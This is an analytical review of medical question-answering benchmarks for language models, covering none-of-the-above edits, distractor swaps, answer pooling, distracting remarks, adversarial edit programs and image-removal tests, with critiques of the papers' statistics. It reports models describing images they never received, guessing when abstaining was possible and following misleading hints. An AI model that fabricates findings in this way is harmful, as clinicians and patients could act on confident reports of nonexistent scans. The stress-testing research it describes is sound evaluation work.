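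Few answers went from wrong to right, so undeserved marks for NOTA were uncommon. The losses are also larger than an ordinary format change would produce. Gemma 4 31B chose an option in a different position in 22.6% of the NOTA questions, while reordering the options changed 6.3% of its answers across all fifteen datasets in the study.

Only Kev-4B and GLiNER2.5-Decide improved. GLiNER2.5-Decide had the lowest overall accuracy of all 23 models on the unaltered questions, which is another sign that a good NOTA result need not reflect medical skill. Du and colleagues describe no clinical check of the altered questions. If a third of them had a distractor that could be defended as correct, as in Bedi and colleagues' sample, even a model that reasoned flawlessly could miss many of them.

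### NOTA questions that models write themselves

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), each model rewrote questions so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered its own versions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13.

A model that fails this test has contradicted itself, whichever answer is medically correct. It is less clear which step went wrong, because the model may have left a defensible option on the list when it rewrote the question. The samples were small, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.21, and only one of the five question sources was medical.

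### Results for models from mid-2026

The strongest models with published NOTA results on MedQA do much better than those of early 2025. In July 2026, Afrasyab replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers is correct" in the 100 MedQA questions from the reordering test. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a wrong option on 18 of them, GPT-5.5 on 12, Grok 4.3 on 11 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 6. Summarizing this test and another that removed the patient's case, Afrasyab says the best models fail on about one question in ten and the worst on about one in five.

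Larger samples gave similar results on MedQA and much worse ones on MedMCQA:

| Model | MedQA, original | MedQA, with NOTA | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, with NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 92.0% | 90.7% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.3% | 92.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |

The MedQA columns cover 300 questions and the MedMCQA columns cover 200. Scores fall by 1 to 11 points on MedQA, compared with 9 to 38 in Bedi and colleagues' study, and by 12.5 to 30.5 points on MedMCQA. MedMCQA's questions are short, so they give less information for ruling options out and are more likely to have a second defensible answer.

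Results varied little between runs. Afrasyab gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 50 MedQA questions five times, and the model chose a wrong option on 26% to 28% of them each time. Its rate on the set of 300 was 16%, so the choice of questions matters more than random variation between runs.

The prompt also helped these models by telling them that one option indicated a missing answer or insufficient information, and that they should select it if it was the most appropriate. Afrasyab therefore regards the failure rates as close to a best case. The hint might also have made the models choose NOTA too readily, which would raise their scores on this test. Neither Afrasyab nor Du and colleagues tested the strongest models of December 2026.

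Afrasyab's main experiment, on open-ended conversations, gives a reason not to treat the NOTA score as a general measure of caution. Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message and checked whether each model acknowledged the gap or answered with unwarranted confidence. Claude Opus 4.8 was the least overconfident of the four models despite doing worst on the 100 NOTA questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on those questions and was the most overconfident.

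## Changing the wrong options or the wording of the case

Some tests keep the correct answer on the list but replace the wrong options with easier or harder ones, or add an irrelevant remark to the case. A model that then switches away from the correct answer has made an error, but whether that error reveals a shortcut depends on the edit.

### Distractors from other questions

Gu and colleagues used the 175 journal questions from their reordering test, all of which need an image. Each question has five options, and they replaced one, two, three and then all four of the wrong ones with options from other questions in the same collection. The models answered every version with and without the image.

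| Distractors replaced | GPT-5, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | GPT-5, with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 37.1% | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 38.9% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 35.4% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 26.9% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 17.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

When the image is included, swapping the distractors makes the question easier. Suppose a photograph shows a rash and the original options are five rashes that look alike. If the four distractors become a broken wrist, a stomach ulcer, a cataract and a kidney stone, a model can answer correctly just by recognizing that the photograph shows skin. The paper describes the replacements as "irrelevant" in its text and "plausible" in a table caption. The rise of almost 25 points fits "irrelevant" better.

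Without the image, the stem is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and a broken wrist is as good a guess as a rash. A model with nothing to go on should score about 20%, and GPT-5 does once all four distractors have gone. The odd result is therefore the 37.7% at the start. GPT-5 would get that score if it could identify the key on about 22% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest:

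22.1% + (77.9% ÷ 5) = 37.7%

This is good evidence of a shortcut, and it also narrows down what the shortcut could be. The key stayed on the list throughout. If its own wording marked it as correct, for example by being unusually precise, it should still have stood out among options taken from other questions, unless those were mostly the keys to their own questions. The clue was more likely in the original list as a whole. The key may have shared the most features with its distractors, as in the convergence error described earlier. Or the models may have memorized the list, since a set of five diagnoses could identify a particular question even when the wording "What is the diagnosis?" could not. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

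### The "Unknown" option

In another version, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". When the image is missing, "Unknown" is the honest choice, although it is scored as wrong.

Without the image, GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 45.7% and o4-mini's from 33.7% to 42.3%. According to the paper's text, every model gained, but its table shows o3's score falling from 37.7% to 34.3%. With the image, all five models gained between 2 and 7 points.

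Gu and colleagues conclude that models treat "Unknown" as a weak distractor rather than a chance to abstain. GPT-5's score supports this. If the model identified the correct answer on the same 22% of questions and guessed evenly among the four remaining diagnoses on the rest, it would score 41.6%, close to its actual score. A borrowed diagnosis had the opposite effect, lowering its score to 33.1%, presumably because a model that can't see the image can't rule out an unrelated diagnosis such as a broken wrist.

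GPT-5's higher score here is a bad sign, because the model gained marks by guessing when it could have declined to answer. On text questions, Guo and colleagues found that models chose wrong answers more often when the options included "I don't know".

### Harder distractors from a knowledge graph

Yang and colleagues used PrimeKG to make the distractors harder. PrimeKG is a medical knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them, and it covers 17,080 diseases and about four million relationships.

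The language model DeepSeek V3 picks out the medical terms in the question and its correct answer, and a program finds them in the graph. Starting from a term in the question, the program follows links between entries. At each step it favors entries close in meaning to the question and answer combined, but avoids those that match the answer itself. From "chest pain", for example, it might pass through a lung disease to one of that disease's complications. DeepSeek V3 then turns these paths into new distractors, which it is told to make misleading but strictly incorrect.

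For comparison, the same model also wrote distractors without the graph:

| Model | Questions | Original distractors | Written without the graph | Written with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Average of six sets | 67.0% | 59.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | MedQA | 85.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | MedXpertQA | 21.7% | 37.6% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of six sets | 71.5% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
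| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedQA | 88.6% | 69.8% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedXpertQA | 30.0% | 45.9% | 36.8% |

All six models in the study lost between 10 and 12 points on average with the graph-based distractors. But on MedQA, both models in the table scored lower with distractors written without the graph. On MedXpertQA, a set of very difficult specialist questions, both kinds of machine-written distractor made the test easier than the original distractors did.

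I would not read these drops as evidence of a shortcut, because a wrong option closer to the correct answer takes finer knowledge to reject, and doctors would presumably lose marks too. Some of the new options may also be defensible, because the method looks for options close to the correct answer, and an instruction to keep them incorrect doesn't guarantee that they are. The experiment does show how much a MedQA score depends on the particular wrong answers. DeepSeek V3 could score 85% or 65% on the same cases with the same correct answers.

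Adding distractors also lowers scores, partly because guesses are less likely to be right. In Guo and colleagues' experiment on MedQA, going from one distractor to two lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score by about 14 points and Qwen 2.5 72B's by about 7. A model that guessed every answer would lose about 17 points, falling from 50% to 33%, so much of the small model's larger loss could come from guessing.

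### Pooling the options of several questions

Writing new distractors takes work and can introduce errors. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose reusing the existing ones. Their method, answer pooling, combines all the options from several questions on a related topic into one list. The model must match each question with its answer and may use each option only once.

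For example, the chest question could be combined with two others about the lungs, so that the model has to pick pneumothorax from a list containing the options for all three. If nothing else on the longer list fits, a model that can answer the question without help from the options should still choose pneumothorax, but one that chose it because the three original alternatives looked worse might now choose something else. Eltahir and colleagues call the resulting fall in accuracy the "elimination credit", meaning the marks that models gained in the ordinary format by ruling out a few options.

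They applied the method to eight sets of questions in September 2026. One was the image version of MedXpertQA, in groups of three questions with five options each. The chance of getting a whole group right by luck drops from 1 in 125 to 1 in 2,730 (15 × 14 × 13). Nine open models took this test, including these four:

| Model | Each question with its own five options | Pool of fifteen options | Fall in points |
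|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42.9% | 34.9% | 8.0 |
| InternVL3 14B | 25.5% | 19.1% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 29.8% | 25.9% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.0% | 21.5% | 2.5 |

The term "elimination credit" is too strong here, because random guessing alone can produce as large a fall in the score. If Qwen3.5 27B reliably answered 28.6% of the questions correctly and picked at random among all the options for the rest, it would score 42.9% with five options and 33.4% with fifteen. That fall is slightly larger than the one observed.

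Gemma 3 27B scored only 4 points above chance on the ordinary questions, but it still scored 21.5% when the options were pooled across questions, where blind guessing would give under 7%. It could probably tell which five options belonged to each question and guessed among them. On a reading-comprehension set, Eltahir and colleagues found that 82% to 97% of a model's choices came from the question's own options. Pooling therefore seems to remove less of the help that answer options give than its design suggests, at least for models that know few of the answers.

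They ruled out the length of the list as the cause. When they filled the pool with correct answers from unrelated groups, seven vision models averaged 79.8% on MMMU-Pro, a general image exam, compared with 39.5% on the ordinary questions. This matches GPT-5's result when it could see the image and the distractors were irrelevant.

Deleting some of the correct answers from a pool and allowing "none" as a reply can also test abstention. On the medical image questions, the nine open models gave an answer other than "none" to 96% to 100% of the questions whose correct answer had been deleted. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model in the study, did so for 54%. Its score on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro fell only from 89.8% to 88.6% with pooling, which suggests that pooling itself lowers strong models' scores little. Eltahir and colleagues did not convert MedQA, where high scores most need such a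 test.

### Brand names and generic names

One of the smallest possible edits to the case itself is to change a drug's name. Replacing "acetaminophen" with "Tylenol", a brand of the same drug, would not change the right answer.

Gallifant and colleagues made this kind of swap in *Language models are surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks* (2024), and their result is in the title. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

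If a model's score falls when a brand name replaces a generic one, the model may have memorised the question's wording or, more ordinarily, lost a clue to what the drug does. Generic names often contain such clues. Most drugs ending in "-olol", for instance, are beta blockers, which slow the heart. Brand names usually lack these endings. Pharmacology students learn the endings too, and using one is a shortcut only if the question was meant to test knowledge of the individual drug.

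*What's in a Name?* (2026) is also about how language models use such word parts as shortcuts, and *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too heavily on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

### Irrelevant remarks

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added one irrelevant sentence, written by GPT-4o, to each MedQA question. Each sentence uses a term from a randomly chosen wrong option. The resulting test, MedDistractQA, has two versions. In one, the term is used in a joke or in another non-medical sense. In the other, the medical detail is about someone other than the patient, such as a relative or a pet. In that version, the sentence added to the chest question might be "His aunt mentioned that her neighbour had pneumonia last winter."

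In one published example, a six-year-old boy has bloody urine, and the question is what kind of virus is responsible. A sentence added to the case has the patient joking that a mystery novel's plot is "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o described this as a direct clue and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, even though it also wrote that the virus it was describing doesn't typically cause urinary infections.

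Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 17.8 points with the jokes and by 1.3 to 17.9 points with the remarks about other people. Commercial models lost just under 4 points on average, and general open models lost almost 11. Reasoning models from early 2025, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were the most robust. Medical training made no significant difference overall, and neither did telling the models to ignore irrelevant information.

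Part of the drop may come from adding text of any kind. When Vishwanath and colleagues instead added relevant extracts from a standard medical textbook, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 10.3. An experimenter would have to change what the remark points to in order to show that models were following it and not just scoring lower because the prompt was longer.

Hong, Son and colleagues (*EXCISE*, October 2026) first built a harsher version of the test. For every wrong option in a question, GPT-OSS-120B wrote eight candidate remarks, and they kept the one that most misled the same model. Two doctoral students in epidemiology at a medical school checked 100 of the questions and found none in which a remark changed the correct answer.

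| Model | MedQA | MedDistractQA | Harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

The remarks were chosen for their power to mislead, so the last column is closer to a worst case than to what a stray comment would normally do. Qwen3 8B lost less when it reasoned before answering, but it still lost about 20 points.

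They then gave four models remarks that pointed to the correct option:

| Added remark | Average accuracy of four models |
|---|---|
| None | about 65% |
| Points to a wrong option | 40.8% |
| Points to the correct option | 78.5% |

Adding irrelevant remarks, such as one about somebody's parrot, raised the average score by almost 14 points, although such remarks can't make a question medically easier. The models were treating them as hints. This is the clearest evidence of a shortcut among the edits to the case. The habit would help on ordinary exams, where examiners seldom mention a medical term for no reason.

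The models still had the knowledge they needed, since accuracy returned to 64.4% when Hong and colleagues blocked them from using the misleading remark while processing later parts of the text. But recognizing that a remark was misleading didn't always stop a model from using it. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B called a remark about a parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers a red herring, then used it as a clue and answered "teardrop cells".

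All nine models in this experiment are open, and none has more than 27 billion parameters. The commercial models in the other experiment date from early 2025 or before. Scores fell less for the stronger models in that experiment, so I expect only small drops for the best models of December 2026, but neither experiment includes them.

### Misleading details about the patient

Unlike a remark about a parrot, a detail about the patient might bear on the diagnosis. Suppose the man in the chest question had taken a long flight the day before. Long flights raise the risk of a clot in the lung, so a doctor should take that possibility seriously, but the missing breath sounds and hollow-sounding chest still point to a pneumothorax.

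*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) tested the models of the time by adding misleading patient characteristics to exam questions. A model that changes its answer because of such a detail has weighed the evidence badly, which is a different error from following an irrelevant hint. These edits also need closer medical checking than adding a joke does, because a detail that misleads a model may also change the right answer.

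Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, took 100 MedQA questions that each of 16 models had answered correctly. An attacking program had up to five rounds of edits to make the model change its answer. It could choose from six kinds of edit, including extra wrong options and distracting remarks, and adapt to the model's earlier replies. It succeeded on 94% of the questions overall, and on 69% for o4-mini, the most resistant model.

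Those figures don't mean that a single edit would overturn 94% of a model's correct answers. If every round had the same independent chance of success, 43% per round would be enough:

1 − (0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57) = 0.94, or 94%

For o4-mini, a 21% failure rate per round would be enough to produce the overall failure rate. The rounds were not independent, because the program learned from each reply, but the calculation shows how much repeated attempts can raise the failure rate.

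The six edits also test different things. Inverting the question, for example by asking which option is *not* the treatment, was the most effective and worked 60% of the time, but it changes the correct answer and tests whether the model follows the new wording. The distracting remarks are closer to those in MedDistractQA. A preprint of the study, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), includes the instructions for writing these remarks, with examples such as "The patient's dog has diabetes and cannot see properly."

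Before the attack, Pan and colleagues told the models that more than one option could be correct, and this instruction alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%. The scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%, while those of o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90%. A model that follows the new instruction may reasonably select a second option, so this fall is poor evidence of a shortcut. The study appeared in July 2026, but the models it names date from 2025 or earlier.

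## Withholding the image

Many medical questions come with an image, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a rash or a microscope image. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can answer them. To see how much the image contributes, an experimenter asks each question with and without it.

In the image version of the chest question, an X-ray replaces the examination findings. Without the X-ray, nobody could tell air around the lung from fluid. A single correct answer of "pneumothorax" could be a lucky guess, but if a model keeps getting such questions right without the images, its answers must depend on something else.

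### Six sets of image questions

Most of the published results come from six sets of questions:

| Question set | Content | Format | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | Image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Five options | 20% |
| JAMA | Patient cases with images from another medical journal, *JAMA* | Four options | 25% |
| VQA-RAD | 430 test questions, each about one radiology image | Yes or no | 50% |
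| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 specialist-level questions with one or more images | Five options | 20% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 questions about microscope images | Five options | 20% |
| ReXVQA | About 696,000 questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies | Four options | 25% |

A score of 55% means almost nothing on VQA-RAD but is far above chance on MicroVQA.

The sets also test different skills. Nearly half of the VQA-RAD questions ask whether something is present in the image. The MedXpertQA-MM questions are mainly about diagnosis, with smaller groups on treatment and basic science. MicroVQA is about biological research rather than patient care, and many of its questions ask for a hypothesis or the next experiment. ReXVQA covers what an X-ray does and does not show, where a finding is and what might explain it.

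Gu and colleagues removed the images from the two journal sets. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) used the other four sets and three general, non-medical ones.

### Journal questions without their images

Gu and colleagues removed the image in two of their tests and swapped it for a different one in another. They also reordered the options, replaced the distractors and examined the models' written reasoning. Topol (2026), a co-author, announced in June that *Nature Medicine* had published the study. The announcement names Claude 3.5, which does not appear in the results of the 2025 preprint, so the journal's figures may differ from the preprint's.

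For the preprint, the models answered 1,141 JAMA questions and 743 NEJM questions with and without the images. They also answered the 175 NEJM questions from the reordering test, which clinicians had judged to need the image. Each cell below gives the score with the image, then the score without it:

| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
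| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 79.9% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.6% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

In the published examples, Gu and colleagues removed the image but left a marker for it in the prompt. The prompt also required the model to answer with one of the options, which puts some pressure on it to guess. Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage mode" for asking an image question this way, with no image and no warning that it is missing.

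### Why a small fall may be harmless

Without the images, GPT-5's score on JAMA fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or 42 correct answers out of 1,141. This could mean that the model doesn't use most of the images, or equally that the text of the cases contains enough information to answer without them.

If the original chest question included an X-ray, a doctor could still make the diagnosis from the text alone, which describes absent breath sounds and a hollow sound when the chest is tapped. Removing the X-ray would not distinguish a model that reads X-rays perfectly from one that ignores them, because both would answer correctly with or without it.

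Many JAMA questions seem to be like this. Gu and colleagues had three board-certified clinicians rate the question sets on a three-point scale for several features, including whether a person could answer correctly without looking at the image. The clinicians judged JAMA mostly solvable from the text, and their agreement on this feature was high across the question sets.

A larger fall can be just as hard to read. Suppose that the 175 questions that need an image are among the 743 NEJM questions, and that the text is enough for all the others. GPT-5 got 116 of the 175 right with the images. Blind guessing would give it about 35 without them, so it would lose 81 correct answers:

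81 ÷ 743 = 10.9%

Without the images, GPT-5 correctly answered 66 of the 175 NEJM questions that require them, compared with the 35 expected from blind guessing. Only the separate score on those questions reveals this problem, because GPT-5's overall fall of 13.3 points is consistent with a model that relies on the images where it should and guesses when they are missing. About half of the net loss came from the other 568 questions, where removing the image evidently hurt as well.

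### Questions that need the image

GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly (37.7%). Guessing among five options would score at least that high in fewer than one test in a million, so luck does not explain the result. Three other models did almost as well.

One of the published questions asks only "What is the diagnosis?" The options are carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria, all of which can cause visible skin changes. The answer is dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini chose it without the photograph, while o3 chose endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining.

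GPT-4o replied that it could not view the image and asked for a description. Such refusals count as wrong, which explains its 3.4% score. But on another question, about a malformation at the base of the brain, it answered without the image and named a different condition.

GPT-4o has the lowest score in the table because it most often declined to answer without the image, as a careful doctor would. The score does not show that it lacks the shortcuts the other models use, since it might have chosen just as well if it had guessed. It lost only one point on JAMA, so it seems to have answered when the text was sufficient.

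Gu and colleagues calculate a robustness score from five of their tests, and GPT-4o's refusals lower its result on one test and raise it on another. In the first, a model loses marks if its accuracy falls when the images are removed. In the second, which uses the 175 questions, it loses marks if its accuracy stays above 20%. By their formulas, GPT-4o scores lower than GPT-5 on the first test (0.88 against 0.93, where 1 is best) and higher on the second (1.00 against 0.78). A model that used images perfectly would also lose marks on the first test, so the average of the five tests is a poor guide to whether a model uses the image.

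The 37.7% score is better evidence, but it also has limits. Gu and colleagues report no scores for doctors who took the 175 questions without the images, and an experienced doctor might also beat 20% by knowing what kinds of pictures journals tend to print. Their distractor test helps because it showed that GPT-5's advantage came from the original list of options.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

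A model that answers without an image may be deliberately guessing, or it may respond as if the image were there. Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0 to measure how often models do the latter. It has 200 open-ended questions about images that the models never receive, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and skin lesions to birds, paintings and licence plates.

The researchers sent each question without its image and with no other instructions. They then used GPT-5 to check whether the reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, and on average more than 60% of their replies were mirages.

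In one example, Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray and say whether anything was abnormal. It wrote a report in the format radiologists use, including the line "No visible pneumothorax". When two models received the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

Small changes to the prompt had a large effect. A common instruction in tests of these models, to base statements on the visual evidence, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The models detected missing images more often in their makers' chat apps than through the programming interface that researchers use, but this difference disappeared when the message stated that it had one attachment.

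The 60% figure is approximate. The judge's instructions do not require it to check whether a reply describes anything visual, so it could also count other confident replies. GPT-5 judged its own replies as well as those of the other models. Some of the questions also presuppose a finding, such as one about what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. But the published replies leave little doubt that the behaviour is real. This matters to hospitals because a model could write a confident report even when an image fails to upload.

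Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose images that were not provided. They did this 200 times for each of five image types, including a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but the model named a disease more often than it gave either of those answers. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

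Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards disease. The prompt contributed to it by stating that an image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis. The experiment covers only one model. On an exam, this bias would raise a model's score, because questions that ask for a diagnosis seldom include an image of a healthy patient.

### Accuracy in mirage mode

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models in mirage mode on three medical question sets and three general ones. Their main measure, the mirage score, is a model's accuracy without the image divided by its accuracy with it. They report average mirage scores ranging from 70% to 80% across models and from 60% to 99% across question sets, with the medical sets towards the top of the latter range.

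These percentages are easy to misread. Suppose a model scores 60% without the images and 70% with them on a set of yes/no questions:

60% ÷ 70% = 86%

A model can have a high mirage score and still need the images. If it guessed blindly without them, it would score about 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If it then scored 70% with the images, its mirage score would be 71%.

Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer figure:

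(60% − 50%) ÷ (70% − 50%) = 50%

In this example, the model keeps half of its lead over chance without the images. The yes/no format of VQA-RAD must explain some of the high mirage scores on medical sets. Asadi and colleagues instead point to the difficulty of writing expert-level visual questions and to the role of statistics in medicine.

Results for two of the medical sets are reported in enough detail to make the correction. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without the images.

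| Question set | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share of lead over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
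| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep more than half of their lead over chance on both sets without the images, which is a lot for questions about images. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images but lower without them. It may rely more on the images, or it may have declined to answer more often, as GPT-4o did in the other study. Asadi and colleagues do not report refusals for this test.

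The table also contradicts one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues state that for every model and question set, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. Every mirage score would then be above 50%, but Gemini 3 Pro's is just below that on both sets. Its score on MMMU-Pro, a general set, works out at 55%. To average 70% over all six sets, it would have to average about 90% on the remaining three. The table's figures come from a later part of the paper and may be based on different runs of the models.

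Another weakness of the mirage score is that it depends on the questions as well as the model, which the correction for chance cannot fix. GPT-5's results on the journal questions give it a mirage score of 96% on JAMA, 84% on NEJM and 57% on the 175 questions that need the image. The 96% on JAMA may just reflect cases that a good doctor could also solve from the text.

### Telling the model to guess

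Researchers who build image exams often try to remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone. A common method is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. MicroVQA used this kind of method, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 44% of its questions without the images.

Asadi and colleagues suspected that asking a model to guess makes it perform worse than it can. They tested GPT-5.1 without images on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, once in mirage mode and once after telling it that the image had been removed and that it should guess. Accuracy was lower on all three sets when the model was told to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23, higher with guessing for 5 and tied for 2, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

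They conclude that the model reasons cautiously from the text when it treats the image as missing, but also draws on hidden patterns in the question set when it behaves as though the image were there. They acknowledge that they have not observed this mechanism directly.

Simpler explanations are possible. The prompt that told GPT-5.1 to guess also asked it to explain its answer, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Because that prompt said the image was missing, the model may also have declined to answer more often or picked a safer diagnosis. Describing an imagined image might itself improve the model's answers, because exam images tend to show textbook cases, and describing a typical one could lead the model to the disease that examiners usually have in mind. A fairer comparison would change only the sentence about the missing image and include more than one model.

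Whatever the cause, a filter that relies on asking a model to guess will let through some questions that the model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean, which filters with mirage mode instead.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public part of ReXVQA, with every X-ray removed. The model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is very small by current standards.

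Asadi and colleagues then tested the model on ReXVQA's private test questions. It outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%, though it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points or a relative difference. The model also wrote explanations that described findings on the X-rays, and the researchers could not distinguish some of these explanations from the reference ones.

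Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the result, because Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, about nine months before ReXVQA, and the final test used private questions. But the model could learn from 100,000 examples which answers are usually correct.

Suppose, for example, that many questions ask which of four findings is absent from an X-ray, and that the correct answer is often pneumothorax because few of the patients had one. A model trained on thousands of these questions can learn to choose pneumothorax whenever it is listed. The set has 696,000 questions, too many to write by hand, so it may also contain the kind of cues that machine-written questions can have.

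The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor test of reading X-rays, at least for models that have trained on it. It is much weaker evidence about the leading models, which scored lower and may not have trained on it. The comparison with radiologists is also less damning than it sounds, because they had presumably not studied 100,000 earlier questions from the same source. A radiologist who had might also have learned which answers to expect.

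### Where the correct answers come from

Models can answer image questions correctly without the images for at least four reasons, and the mix of reasons probably differs between question sets.

The most innocent explanation is that the text of a question contains enough information to answer it. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the role of text before any of the models in the tables above were released. This is the best explanation for the JAMA results, since clinicians thought that most of those questions did not need the image. It cannot explain much of GPT-5's score on the 175 NEJM questions, because clinicians chose those questions because they needed the image, and some consist of a single short sentence.

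A model could also score well without the image by relying on how common each finding or disease is. If the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" were "no" for 65% of the X-rays in a set, a model that always answered "no" would score 65%. Knowing which findings are rare is a kind of medical knowledge, but a doctor can't use it to tell whether a particular patient has one. Relying on frequency could raise scores a great deal on VQA-RAD, which has many yes/no questions about whether something is present. It would help less on the journal questions, because journals tend to publish unusual cases and the most common disease among the options is often wrong.

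Patterns in the question set can also help a model answer without the image, and the text-only X-ray model shows how much they can help after training. There is some evidence that models use these patterns even without special training. When Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro the name of the question set, its accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name contains no medical information, so it can only have helped the model use something it had already learned about the set. All their main tests named the set in the prompt, so the mirage scores include this help.

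The name could also have helped the model recall particular questions, which would be contamination. Image questions are especially prone to contamination because their sources are often public. For example, VQA-RAD comes from MedPix, a free online database of medical images and cases. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* notes that models often train on the same material that the test writers used. A model could therefore have trained on the case behind a question even if it had never seen the question.

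For the 175 NEJM questions, the distractor test could not show whether models were using patterns in the options or had seen the questions in training. Testing GPT-5 without images on questions the journal published after its training ended would help to settle this. If it still scored well above 20%, memory could not be the reason. If it dropped to 20%, its original 37.7% was probably due to memory.

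## Checking that the image is used: swapped images and filtered question sets

A model that can answer a question without its image may still use the image when it has one. A more direct test is to swap the image for one that changes the correct answer, such as replacing an X-ray that shows air with one that shows fluid. Another approach is to keep the original images but drop the questions that models can answer without them, so that the score depends more on reading the images.

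### New images for forty journal questions

Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions whose answers depend closely on particular visual features. They searched Google Images for pictures of the same type and body part that showed one of the other diseases in the answer options, and checked by hand that each picture matched its label. The stem and the options stayed the same, but the disease in the new picture became the correct answer.

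| Model | Original image | New image | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | −31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | −33.3 |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | −24.2 |
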